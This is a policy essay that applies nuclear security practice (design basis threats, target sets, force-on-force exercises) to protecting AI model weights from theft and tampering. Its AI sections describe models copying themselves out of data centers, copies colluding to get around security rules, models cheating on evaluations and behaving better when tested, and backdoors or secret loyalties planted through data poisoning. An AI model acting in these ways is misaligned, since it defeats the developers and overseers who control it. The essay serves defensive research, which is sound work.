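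The developer can easily strengthen the approval rule against the pair by having the system choose the colleague at random. If one dishonest employee makes a request, the chance that the accomplice is picked from the other 19 is about 5 percent. Over ten requests, the chance that the accomplice is picked at least once rises to about 42 percent, so the security team should look into requests that an employee makes and then cancels.

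Approval also takes skilled people's time. If the group makes 30 requests a day and a colleague spends ten minutes on each, approvals take five hours of work a day. Managers will be tempted to save most of that time by letting people approve requests without reading them, which would remove most of the protection.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further. It would require two people to authorize critical operations on the most valuable models, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group. Only members of that group could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two authorized people would always have to be present. Researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights.

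These rules make sense against an attacker at the OC5 level. For a less valuable model, a developer could get much of the benefit by giving fewer people access, choosing approvers at random, and having a security team that doesn't report to the head of research.

Insiders are also harder to delay on a computer network than in a nuclear plant. In a plant, a locked door slows even a thief who works there, which gives guards time to arrive. The IAEA notes that someone with privileged access to a network may be able to attack several physically separate systems remotely and at the same time, so it recommends relying less on delay and more on prevention, detection and response. The limit on outgoing data is valuable because it restores some of that delay.

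### Vetting and its costs

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting and monitoring, ranging from basic checks to interviews with employees and people who know them, close monitoring of sensitive work, and restrictions after employees leave. They call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but doubt that it would be enough against a determined state.

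Their doubt is reasonable. A company can check a résumé and a criminal record, but it cannot ask an intelligence agency whether a foreign service has approached the applicant. An honest employee may also become dishonest later.

Even accurate checks will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose one of a developer's 1,000 employees is a spy, and the checks would catch a spy 90 percent of the time but also wrongly flag 5 percent of honest staff. They would flag about 50 honest employees and probably the spy, so only about one in 50 flagged employees would be a spy. The figures are invented, but they show why a flag should lead to a closer look and never be the sole reason for dismissal.

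The checks can also intrude on private life. The IAEA's list of what to review includes medical records, financial records, social media and severe dissatisfaction at work or at home, though the IAEA acknowledges that national law may forbid some of these checks. An employee who expects the company to treat depression as a security risk may avoid seeing a doctor, which is worse for both the employee and the company.

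Dissatisfaction is an especially poor test for insider threats at an AI developer, where employees may object to the company's work for good reasons. A manager could use an insider program to find people who talk to regulators or journalists about safety. Developers should separate the program from ordinary management and protect reports to the regulator. Otherwise, the staff most likely to notice security weaknesses will have reason not to report them.

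Nationality is the most contentious test. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home, and some governments recruit their citizens abroad. A ban on Chinese staff would have excluded Ding, a Chinese citizen, along with every honest Chinese engineer. A foreign intelligence service could still recruit Americans with money or blackmail. American employment law also generally forbids discrimination by national origin.

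People easily confuse ancestry with citizenship. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart illustrated the industry's dependence on foreigners with an informal guess that perhaps 70 percent of xAI's technical staff were East Asian. Some of those people may well be American citizens, and a security team that judged them by appearance would make the same mistake.

Thiergart opposes excluding foreigners. She argued that China has more talent to draw on, so the United States should welcome anyone who wants to help it and can pass a new kind of screening. Her argument is persuasive for most jobs. Engineers who leave because of a nationality rule will also take their knowledge to a competitor, perhaps one in the country the rule was meant to guard against.

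A developer could ask each of the few people who can copy the weights the same questions about specific pressures, such as debts to a foreign company or threats against relatives. Technical limits are fairer still, because they apply equally to a trusted American and a new foreign colleague. A developer that can rely more on these limits also needs to know less about anyone's private life.

### AI models as insiders

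Developers now give AI models some of the access that employees have. A model that writes software may be able to read and change the company's code and start experiments on its computers. It then has all three advantages the IAEA lists: access, authority and knowledge.

Thiergart therefore wants developers to treat models as a new type of insider. She worries that a model might try to copy itself out of the data center or take control of equipment. She does not think containment could hold a vastly superhuman AI forever, but thinks it could give people time to find a better solution.

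*AI Insider Risk*, an article on how security specialists and AI experts could work together, defines a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways." The idea of trust applies fairly well to AI models, because a developer trusts a model whenever it gives the model access to something valuable. A security team only has to ask what the model could do with that access if it behaved badly, not whether a model can really betray anyone.

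Some models would be closer to the IAEA's unwitting insider. A model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document it reads. This is much like an employee clicking a disguised link, except that the same trick may work on every copy of the model.

Many of the measures for people also work for models. A developer can give a model only the access its task requires, run its experiments in a confined environment, record what it does, and require a person's approval before it accesses the weights. In some ways a model is easier to control than an employee, because the developer can record every word it reads or writes and test it thousands of times without raising most of the objections employees would have.

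Background checks and punishment have no real equivalent for AI models. A model has no past employers, debts or family to check, and the threat of prison does not deter it. Behavioral tests are the nearest substitute for vetting, but a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

The two-person rule also fails if both "people" are copies of one model. If two independent reviewers each miss a harmful code change 10 percent of the time, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. Two copies of the same model may miss the same changes, so the chance that both miss a harmful one could be close to 10 percent.

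Collusion could also be much easier for models than for people. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model on its own research and the copies can exchange messages, one that finds a way around a security rule can pass the method to the others. They may all tend to use it because they share the same weights. An employee who tried to recruit 1,000 colleagues would almost certainly approach someone who reported him.

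The IAEA's list of motives (money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion) may also omit a model's reasons for breaking a rule. A model might get around a security measure just to score well on a test, and AISI has found models cheating in its cyber evaluations.

An adversary baseline for AI developers should assume that all copies of a model may act together, so approval by another copy should not count as a second approval. A person should approve any action that could release or alter the weights, even though this will slow automated research.

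## Separate threats of theft and sabotage

An employee with access to a developer's model weights could copy them for a competitor or alter them so that the model fails. American nuclear rules set separate design basis threats for theft and sabotage.

The regulations define radiological sabotage as a deliberate act against a plant or shipment that could endanger the public "by exposure to radiation." Reactors have to defend against only this threat. Their spent fuel contains plutonium, but it is so radioactive that thieves would struggle to carry it away. Under a duty the Nuclear Regulatory Commission restated in June 2026, companies that transport, import or export large stocks of weapons-usable material have to defend against both theft and sabotage, as fuel facilities do.

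The benefit of adding a sabotage threat at fuel facilities is less clear. According to a draft in the voting papers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005), these facilities do not typically hold material that would pose a sabotage threat. The final rule omits that remark from the same passage and applies both threats to them.

### How the two texts became one

The public descriptions of the two attackers used to differ much more. The table compares an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations with the current text.

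| Attribute | Sabotage, before 2007 | Theft, before 2007 | Both threats now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | Not mentioned | Two or more teams | One group, several groups or separate individuals |
| Insiders without an outside assault | One insider | One insider, or several conspiring | "An internal threat" |
| Aids for insiders | Not mentioned | Small tools, substitute material, false documents | Not mentioned |
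| Vehicle bomb | Land vehicle | None | Land vehicle or boat |

In 2007 the Commission removed most of the differences between the two threats by assuming that saboteurs could also split into teams and that thieves could also use vehicle bombs. In the current Code of Federal Regulations, the main remaining difference is that saboteurs may use vehicles to reach "the proximity of vital areas," which contain the equipment that keeps the public safe. The theft text omits those words, presumably because thieves would go to where the nuclear material is stored.

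The merger also removed the most informative part of the old theft text, its mention of substitute material and forged delivery records. A thief uses these to keep the operator from noticing that anything is missing, which a saboteur rarely needs to do. The current text still covers "deceptive actions," which is probably broad enough to include both tricks, but it no longer shows the public how the two attackers differ.

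The separation still determines which attacker each facility must prepare for and what its defenses must prevent. The restricted details also differ, so a fuel facility may have to plan for more saboteurs than thieves, or the reverse. The Commission could achieve much of this with one public description and two lists of facilities, but two descriptions make it easier to strengthen one threat without changing the requirements for operators who face only the other.

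### Getting in and getting out

A thief has to get into a facility and out again with the material, whereas a saboteur only has to get in. Suppose attackers need four minutes to reach a target and the guards need eight minutes to assemble. Saboteurs who need one minute to destroy the equipment finish after five minutes, before the guards are ready. Thieves who need three minutes to open a vault and four to leave are on the site for eleven minutes, so the guards have three minutes to stop them before they leave.

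An operator worried about theft can therefore rely partly on measures that detect the removal of material, such as exit searches, radiation detectors at the gates and regular inventories. These do nothing against an attacker who wants to wreck a pump. To protect against sabotage, the operator has to stop the attackers before they finish or make sure that the damage they do is not enough to cause a radioactive release.

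Whether an attacker needs to move data out or in matters for AI too. At one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about three months, while sending in 250 poisoned documents of four kilobytes each would take about eight seconds. A limit on outgoing data, one of the best defenses against exfiltration, is therefore almost useless against model tampering.

### The formula quantity

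The theft threat applies to an operator only if it has enough material, an amount that the regulations call a formula quantity. The definition that FindLaw reprints counts only uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, uranium-233, and plutonium. The operator adds them up as follows:

grams = U-235 + 2.5 × (U-233 + plutonium)

A weighted total of 5,000 grams or more is a formula quantity. Each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counts as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, presumably because a bomb needs less of either. The threshold is therefore 5,000 grams for uranium-235 alone or 2,000 grams for plutonium alone.

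A facility with 1,000 grams of uranium-235 and 1,600 grams of plutonium just reaches the threshold of 5,000, because 1,000 + 2.5 × 1,600 = 5,000. If the facility ships out one gram of plutonium, the total falls to 4,997.5 and the design basis threat for theft no longer applies. The material is then in a middle category with lighter rules.

The cutoff is abrupt, and the enrichment limit can produce odd results. A store with 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19 percent contains 19 kilograms of uranium-235, almost four times the 5,000-gram threshold. None of it counts toward the formula, so the store stays in the middle category however much the operator accumulates. Some new reactor designs will use fuel in this range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in June 2026 that its rules for the middle category dated from 1979 and did not address risks that studies had identified since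 2001. It proposed requiring operators to detect theft promptly and delay the removal of material in bulk.

The formula still has two advantages. Operators and inspectors can calculate it from an inventory and get the same answer. Operators also can't easily evade it by dividing their stock, because the Commission adds together the material at neighboring sites that one operator controls.

### Target sets

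Sabotage has no comparable formula. A reactor operator instead works from its target sets. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the fuel, and staff can also cool it by opening a valve by hand to let in water from a tank. The two pumps and the valve form one target set, because attackers would have to disable both pumps and keep staff from the valve to stop the cooling.

A real plant has many target sets, and the defense has to save at least one item in each. If one set is pumps A and B and another is pump A and a power line, protecting pump A defeats an attack on either set. The operator can then concentrate its guards and barriers there instead of spreading them over the whole site.

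The Commission has so far defined target sets only in guidance. Its June 2026 proposal would put a definition into the regulations and add the idea of an achievable target set, which meets three conditions:

- the attackers in the design basis threat are capable of disabling everything in it;
- the staff could not repair or offset the damage in time, even after the attack was over;
- the result would be an irreversible release of radiation above a set dose.

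An operator that finds an achievable target set would have to follow the full rules for protecting power reactors. If it finds none only because it relies on guards, alarms or staff to prevent the release, it could limit its program to making sure they work when needed. Only an operator that finds none without relying on any of them would be exempt from most of those rules.

The operator could not assume that its guards would win, but it could count the delay they cause, only when judging whether staff would have time to act. It could rely on staff only if they had trained for the task, had the equipment ready, and could work without interference from the attackers. It would also have to consider cyber attacks, which might disable several items at once.

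This is a sensible way to avoid guarding a reactor that attackers cannot turn into a danger to the public, but it makes mistakes in the design basis threat more serious. At present, attackers stronger than those it describes will at least meet armed guards. Under the proposal, a plant could have no guards because the attackers described were too weak to damage it, and stronger attackers would meet no resistance.

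### A threshold for model weights

A regulator that wanted stricter protection against theft for some AI models would need its own version of the formula quantity, because the SL5 draft lets developers choose which models it covers.

A model's capabilities are the most natural criterion, because they determine how much harm a thief could cause. The security levels that Google DeepMind recommends already depend on them. But a developer can't fully test a model until training is finished, and by then a thief may have been in the network for months. Tests can also miss an ability that someone discovers later.

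Training compute is easier to measure, and the developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But compute is a poor measure of danger and becomes a worse one over time. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a developer could match a covered model with one-ninth of the compute, and a fixed threshold would miss the new model. A threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many harmless models.

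The best rule would probably use both a computing threshold and tests of the model. Strict protection would apply to any training run above a certain amount of computing, and the developer could relax it only after tests showed that the model was not dangerous. A smaller model would be covered as soon as tests showed that it was dangerous. Developers of large but harmless models would spend some money on unnecessary protection, though only for a few months.

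The regulator would also have to decide how to treat a site that holds only part of a model. A thief could steal the weights in parts, just as a nuclear thief could collect plutonium a few grams at a time, so a server holding half of them needs protection even though that half may not work on its own. The Commission's practice of adding up material at neighboring sites addresses this problem well. A developer that splits its weights among eight buildings should protect each building as part of a complete model, unless a thief could do nothing with the pieces from the others.

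The work a thief would still have to do is a better test than the number of bytes stolen, because developers can store each weight with less precision, which might shrink a model to a quarter of its size with little loss of ability. For example, a partial or compressed copy could count as complete if someone could restore most of the model's ability for less than a tenth of what the original training cost. Experts would argue about that figure more than about grams of plutonium.

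### How attackers tamper with models

There is far less work on tampering than on theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that no framework for tampering is equivalent to RAND's scale for the theft of weights. It divides tampering into model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and model subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker's interests.

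Subversion can take several forms. An attacker could give a model a general political bias, which testers can find by asking it enough political questions. Another form is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model encounters a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for government agencies. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

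The easiest method is to poison the training data. Developers collect much of it from the internet, so an attacker can plant harmful text there without breaking into anything. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator showed that this could work outside a laboratory by putting text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

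An attacker may need to poison very little training data to sabotage a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers installed a backdoor with 250 malicious documents. The same number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A separate study of 24 models found that larger ones learned harmful behavior from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did.

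If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays at 250 while data sets grow, inspectors will find them harder to spot. Inspectors who read a million documents chosen at random from a data set of a billion have about a 22 percent chance of seeing even one of the 250. In a data set of ten billion, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent. An inspector who saw a poisoned document also might not recognize it.

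Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few documents can poison a language model of any size. That goes further than the experiment, which tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. The best commercial models are much larger. An attacker cannot be sure that the documents will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray" and doubt that it could produce a secret loyalty.

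An insider can poison training data more effectively than an outsider. After the main training, developers use smaller, mostly private data sets to shape how a model behaves, and an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the poisoning worked. In another experiment, a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response although neither appeared in its training data.

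### A target set for tampering

A developer can use target sets to work out how an attacker could tamper with a model without anyone noticing. In this example, the attacker might corrupt any of the training data, the training code, the stored weights and the evaluation records. The records include test results for each saved version of the model and digital fingerprints of the approved code and weights. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The table is illustrative, but Banerjee and Aarne also recommend fingerprints to detect swapped weights and describe how a comparison with saved versions exposes damaged ones.

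| Attack | What would reveal it | What the attacker must corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the finished weights with a poisoned version | The fingerprint no longer matches | Stored weights and records |
| Add random errors to the weights | The model does worse than the last saved version | Stored weights and records |
| Change the code so that it adds poisoned examples | The code no longer matches the approved version | Training code and records |
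| Poison the data to make the model worse in general | Test results are lower than expected | Training data and records |
| Poison the data to install a backdoor | Perhaps nothing, if no test includes the trigger | Training data alone |

The records are part of every target set except the last. Protecting them well therefore defeats four attacks at once, much like protecting pump A in the reactor example. A developer could keep the records on a separate system where nobody can overwrite them, and have another team repeat some of the tests. Even if an attacker had falsified the results, a later test could then reveal it.

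The Commission's June 2026 proposal includes a similar safeguard for alarms. A reactor would need two alarm stations that no single act could disable, and an operator in one could not switch off an alarm unless the operator in the other agreed. An AI developer could likewise require two teams to approve any change to the records. The teams should report to different managers, because a manager with authority over both could single-handedly corrupt everything in the target set. Banerjee and Aarne worry especially about senior executives, who can often override security controls.

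The backdoor is the hardest problem, because its target set has only one item. An engineer who found that a single broken pump could cause a release would add a second pump. A developer could likewise add another check that does not depend on the training data being clean, such as searching the finished model for suspicious patterns, or monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions. Banerjee and Aarne propose both methods but consider them significantly underdeveloped.

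The developer also has to find the tampering before it releases the model. If it does, it can go back to a clean version and lose only money and a few months. In a hypothetical case that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a company doesn't discover until nine months after release that its coding model has been adding subtle flaws to software. By then banks, military suppliers and government agencies have used the code, and nobody can easily tell which parts are safe. In the Commission's terms, a target set that was not achievable before release becomes achievable afterward.

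### One baseline or two?

The strongest practical reason for a single baseline is that the same access often allows both theft and sabotage. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account may be able to copy the weights or replace them, and the security team cannot know which he intends. Nevo's proposal uses SL5 as the goal for protection against theft, malicious modification and sabotage alike. He wants developers to secure every means of reaching the weights so that no one acting alone can copy or change them.

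One attack can also combine theft and sabotage. A foreign intelligence service could steal a model, study the copy to find out what the developer's tests miss, and then poison the data for the next version. If separate teams worked from separate baselines, each might prepare for only half of the attack. The nuclear experience also suggests using a shared baseline, since the Commission began with two different descriptions and ended up with nearly identical ones.

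But many attackers have a reason to commit only theft or only sabotage. Criminals can sell stolen weights, but Banerjee and Aarne see little profit for them in tampering and leave criminals out of their main list of attackers. They think terrorists are moderately likely to try tampering, mostly by crudely poisoning public data. A terrorist group might have no computers that could run a stolen model. An AI model could also be the attacker if it interfered with its successor's training to pass on its own goals.

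Defenses against theft and tampering can even conflict. A one-way link can stop the weights from leaving or poisoned documents from entering, but not both. Protection against tampering also has to begin earlier, when the developer collects its data, before there are weights to steal or abilities to test. A threshold based on the amount of computing is therefore more useful for tampering than one based on the finished model's abilities.

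The two baselines also don't need to cover the same models. Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose models to avoid burdening smaller developers. But an attacker might want to sabotage a less advanced model that steers a military drone, even if nobody would want to steal it. If a company lets anyone download its model, it doesn't need to protect the weights from theft, but users still need to know that nobody has tampered with them.

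A regulator should therefore write one description of the attackers' people, money, skills and access, and attach two separate duties to it. The theft duty would apply to models that would be dangerous if stolen, and a developer would fail it if a usable copy got out. The tampering duty would apply to models that other people depend on, and a developer would fail it if it released a corrupted model without noticing. The description must also include an attacker with no access, who only publishes text and waits for the developer to collect it for training.

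## Testing defenses with simulated attacks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses force-on-force exercises to check whether an operator could stop the attacker described in the design basis threat. In these exercises, a trained team attacks a working plant with simulated weapons. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to conduct such evaluations at least once every three years and to imitate the design basis threat as closely as practicable.

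### How an exercise runs

An exercise takes two separate weeks at the plant. According to a background paper by the NRC, its inspectors spend the first week planning. They tour the site, study the operator's defensive plan, and use a model of the plant to play through possible attacks. Active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command then help them design an attack on a target set to probe the plan's weak points. The mock attackers turn this outline into a detailed plan and rehearse it.

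The operator has two weeks to prepare, or three from 2027. Its staff arrange the simulations and write instructions for the controllers. Controllers are referees who follow both sides and might decide, for example, whether a pretend explosive would have opened a door. The operator's staff can object that part of the attack is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat. They also see the attackers' plan, so they have to keep it secret from the guards.

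During the exercise week, the plant needs two guard forces, one to fight the mock attackers and one to protect the plant from real ones. Weapons fire blanks, and laser equipment records the hits. The mock attackers try to reach everything in a target set and pretend to destroy it. At a fuel facility, they may try to steal nuclear material instead.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, lists four possible results:

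- effective, if the guards carry out the defensive plan successfully;
- marginal, if the attackers destroy part of a target set but not all of it;
- ineffective, if the defense fails;
- indeterminate, if something such as a controller's mistake distorts the outcome.

After a failure, the operator takes temporary measures while it works on a permanent fix. These might include more armed guards, physical security or computer security, according to RadWaste Monitor, a trade publication. Exercises can also expose faults that don't cause the operator to fail. For instance, inspectors have told operators to improve how guards move and identify targets so that the guards don't shoot each other.

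### The record

The NRC's earlier program, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE), began in 1991. At nearly half of the plants tested, the mock attackers got in quickly and simulated enough damage to cause a meltdown, according to the Committee to Bridge the Gap's *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*. The program had stopped by the autumn of 1998, when NRC (1998) announced that chairman Shirley Ann Jackson had ordered it to resume immediately. Eleven sites had not yet been tested.

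GAO's audit *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) found serious weaknesses in these exercises. The NRC tested each plant only once every eight years. Operators used stronger defenses than on a normal day, the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some participants carried rubber guns. The exercises also didn't test the full design basis threat.

Most of these faults favored the defenders, so the attackers' success at nearly half of the plants looks more worrying. The rubber guns could have favored either side, because somebody had to judge who had hit whom.

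The NRC replied that GAO "misrepresents the current high level of security" by overlooking improvements since September 11. GAO had already said that most of those changes strengthened security at the plants rather than the NRC's oversight. The NRC had suspended its regular security inspections and its exercises after the attacks.

A redesigned program started in November 2004, with exercises at each plant every three years. GAO warned that year that the NRC was relying largely on these exercises to test the operators' new security plans, although it would need three years to reach every site.

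The attackers have won far less often since then. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity* describes a period in which the defense failed in one exercise and succeeded in 64. In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. It canceled three others because of bad weather and a government shutdown. From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year.

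The plants are probably much harder to attack now because operators added guards and barriers after 2001. But the tests changed too, so the earlier and later results aren't directly comparable. The NRC reports that exercises still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans."

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rated all eight failures since 2018 as green, its lowest level of significance. That rating is hard to understand for a test in which the attackers simulated destroying everything they needed to cause a serious accident. A member of the public who saw only the color would not know that the guards had lost.

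### Who plays the attackers?

The redesigned program gave the attackers better training, but it also led GAO to question their independence. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute hired the security company Wackenhut to manage them. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so the attackers would often face guards employed by the company that managed them.

Wackenhut also guarded Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that some guards there had seen the attack scenarios before a test in 2003. This shows how easily a company that supplies both the guards and the mock attackers can spoil a test by letting its guards see the plan, though it doesn't prove that anyone cheated at a power plant.

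In 2005 Congress required the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results. But the industry still manages the mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute runs one team, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run another. Operators may also set up their own teams if NRC staff approve.

As safeguards, the NRC has its inspectors and military advisers oversee the mock attackers, supplies standard laser equipment, and designs the attacks with little help from the operator. These precautions are sensible, but an attacker whose employer wants good relations with plant owners still has little reason to be inventive.

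### Advance notice

Operators know when the mock attack will come. The Committee to Bridge the Gap complained that operators typically had six months' notice under OSRE. By 2012 they had about six weeks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*. The report accepted that some warning was necessary because the plant had to arrange a second guard force. A surprise mock attack would also be dangerous, since guards who thought it was real might fire live ammunition.

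An announced exercise therefore measures how well a plant can defend itself when it is ready, but gives little evidence of how well it is defended on an ordinary night. GAO's 2003 audit described one guard whom an inspector found asleep on duty for more than half an hour, and another who falsified records to show he had checked doors when he hadn't. Neither would probably have done this during an exercise. Small unannounced checks, such as setting off a fence alarm to see who responds, would test daily alertness without endangering anyone.

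### Handing the tests to operators

Operators also run exercises and drills themselves. The table compares them with the NRC's exercises and shows what would change.

| | NRC-led exercise | Operator's full exercise | Tactical drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check the defense against the design basis threat | Test the whole defense and train guards | Practice part of the response |
| Frequency now | One every three years since January 2026, previously two | At least once a year | Four times a year |
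| Who designs it | The NRC, with a larger role for operators that want one | The operator | The operator |
| Planned change | Ends after 2028 | The NRC watches one every three years in place of its own test | Twice a year |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s June 2026 proposal to halve the drills would also require each guard to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. The NRC argues that operators have mature training programs and that full exercises use more resources than any other part of those programs. Each plant would still hold a full exercise every year, but a guard who left after two years might never take part in one.

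The larger change came in April 2026, when the commissioners voted to phase out the NRC's own exercises, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported. The NRC's staff had recommended two exercises per inspection in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), arguing that a single exercise can end quickly or test only a narrow kind of attack. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted no NRC-led exercises.

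The NRC commissioners' decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026), keeps one NRC-led exercise per plant until the end of 2028, along with an inspection of one operator-run exercise. After that, the NRC will only watch a single operator-run exercise. The staff must give the commissioners a plan for the change by June 2028.

This makes the tests much less independent. The NRC says operator-run exercises don't use its three safeguards against conflicts of interest. The law also requires the NRC to "conduct" the evaluations, and critics could reasonably ask whether watching an operator test itself meets that requirement.

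Other changes make the results harder to interpret. The NRC will stop calling exercises effective or ineffective, and a defeat will no longer count as a violation by itself. NRC staff said that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over the scenarios, and that pauses and simulations can distort a result. These are fair reasons to examine how the guards lost, but they don't justify ending the record of defeats. The annual report to Congress will no longer be able to include the number of defeats.

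The staff also plan to limit how many of the attacker's capabilities a single exercise can include, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. The exercises will omit some tactics that are hard to simulate, and inspectors will look for vulnerabilities to those tactics in other ways. The staff acknowledged that people might conclude that the exercises no longer test the full design basis threat, a criticism GAO had made of OSRE.

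The NRC says that the changes use resources better and that it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios. Operators know their plants best, and some will find weaknesses an inspector would miss. But the public has to trust them to look for those weaknesses, and the NRC is reducing its own tests while proposing to let operators practice less.

### What a pass proves

Even a well-run exercise gives only a little information about a plant's chance of defeating an attack. Suppose that chance is *p* in every exercise, and that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of winning *n* exercises in a row is then *p*ⁿ. The lowest chance that the record leaves reasonably plausible, called the 95 percent lower bound, is the one at which such a winning streak would happen only 5 percent of the time:

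*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Wins without a loss | 95% lower bound on the chance of winning | Years needed at one exercise every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | 22% | 6 |
| 3 | 37% | 9 |
| 10 | 74% | 30 |
| 59 | 95% | 177 |

A plant that has won all three of its exercises could therefore have only a 37 percent chance of winning the next one. It would need 59 straight wins to show that its chance is at least 95 percent. That many exercises would take so long that the guards, the equipment and probably the reactor would change before they were finished.

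Combining the results from all plants gives a better estimate, but only for the average plant. In 2025 the guards saved at least part of the target set in 31 of 33 exercises, or 94 percent. The same calculation, adjusted to allow for losses, gives a lower bound of about 82 percent for the average success rate. But the average would also be 94 percent if guards won 98 percent of the time at 50 plants and only half the time at four others. Terrorists who could identify those four plants would have an even chance of beating the guards.

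The number of exercises matters most at those plants. A plant that defeats the mock attackers half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing one exercise and a 25 percent chance of passing both of two. The staff's proposal for two exercises per inspection would have raised the chance of catching such a plant from 50 to 75 percent.

These figures don't measure the chance of defeating real terrorists. Inspectors make the exercise harder for the guards by targeting weak points, but advance notice makes it easier. The calculation also can't include the evidence from inspections, engineering studies and rehearsals, and most of the NRC's confidence has to come from that evidence.

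The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) recounts that the 2016 decision equating "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" concerned this exercise program. "Reasonable" is probably more accurate, given how little a handful of exercises can show. But without a number, a plant with a 60 percent chance of stopping an attack and one with a 99 percent chance could both claim reasonable assurance. A regulator could at least publish the number of tests, the number of losses and the resulting lower bound on the defenders' chance of success.

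### How regulators test banks

The NRC checks operators' computer defenses mainly through inspections, which produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects the number of findings to fall as operators' cybersecurity programs mature, and the commissioners have approved inspecting the programs every three years instead of every two.

Financial regulators have gone further and require or encourage simulated attacks on working computer systems. The Bank of England started its program, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required such tests of the financial companies that regulators select, normally at least every three years. A test under the EU rules runs roughly as follows:

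1. The bank appoints a small control team to manage the test. The bank's other employees, including those who defend its network, don't know about it.
2. The control team and the regulator agree which functions to test, such as payments, and what the testers should try to reach.
3. A threat intelligence company studies who might attack this bank and how, and writes realistic scenarios.
4. Testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a head start, such as a working account, so that the test also covers the inner defenses.
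5. The testers and the defenders compare records and replay parts of the attack together.
6. The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator confirms that the test followed the rules.

These tests are more realistic than a nuclear exercise because the bank's security team isn't warned. A bank can do this safely because nobody is at risk of being shot by mistake. It also doesn't need a second security team, since the same people can respond to testers and real criminals at once.

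Each bank faces scenarios based on its own likely attackers, whereas every comparable nuclear plant must defeat the same design basis threat. The bank tests also have no pass mark. The regulator confirms only that the bank completed a proper test, even if the testers reached everything they were looking for. This approach works for finding weaknesses, but it would not be enough to decide whether a developer may keep a dangerous model.

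Banks also normally hire and pay the testers, so a tester who hopes for more work has some reason to test less aggressively, though the regulator's supervision and outside threat intelligence make this harder. DORA lets some companies use their own employees as testers, but they must bring in outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders.

### Proposals for testing AI developers

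Mitch and colleagues describe four approaches to AI security. The strictest would make government attack tests compulsory, and the voluntary one would offer them as a service. The two in between would instead use regular scans for known weaknesses and outside audits. A scan can find an unpatched program, but it can't show whether a patient attacker could combine several small weaknesses to reach the weights.

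The quarterly mock attacks in Nevo's sprint would give a developer far more practice than the nuclear schedule would, but four full tests a year might leave too little time to fix the weaknesses found in each one.

No government appears to have published the results of a test of an AI developer's own defenses. AISI's published cyber tests examine how well models can carry out attacks, not whether a particular company could stop a theft.

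### A government test for one developer

The following design combines the nuclear and banking methods to test a developer against a routine state operation at the OC4 level. All its figures are illustrative.

| Question | Choice |
|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Twelve government specialists who have never worked for the developer |
| Who supervises? | A test director from the regulator, who can stop the test at any time |
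| Who knows in advance? | At most five people at the developer |
| Where do the attackers start? | On the internet for four weeks, with one office computer for the next six, and with a researcher's account for the last six |
| What do they try to take? | Dummy weights, protected exactly like the real ones |
| How long does it last? | 16 weeks |
| When do they win? | When they could have copied a usable model before anyone stopped them |
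| Who sees the result? | The developer and regulator in full, legislators in a restricted version, and the public in outline |

#### The attackers and their head start

A real OC4 operation may use 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks of work. Twelve testers working for 16 weeks provide 192 person-weeks, less than 4 percent of that, so they need a head start. The developer should give them its network plans, which a patient spy could eventually obtain, and the director should let them bypass a few defenses, as the one-page specification allows.

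Giving the testers a researcher's account for the last six weeks of the test ensures that they reach the defenses around the weights. Otherwise, they might never get past the company's email system, and the developer wouldn't learn whether a dishonest employee could take the model.

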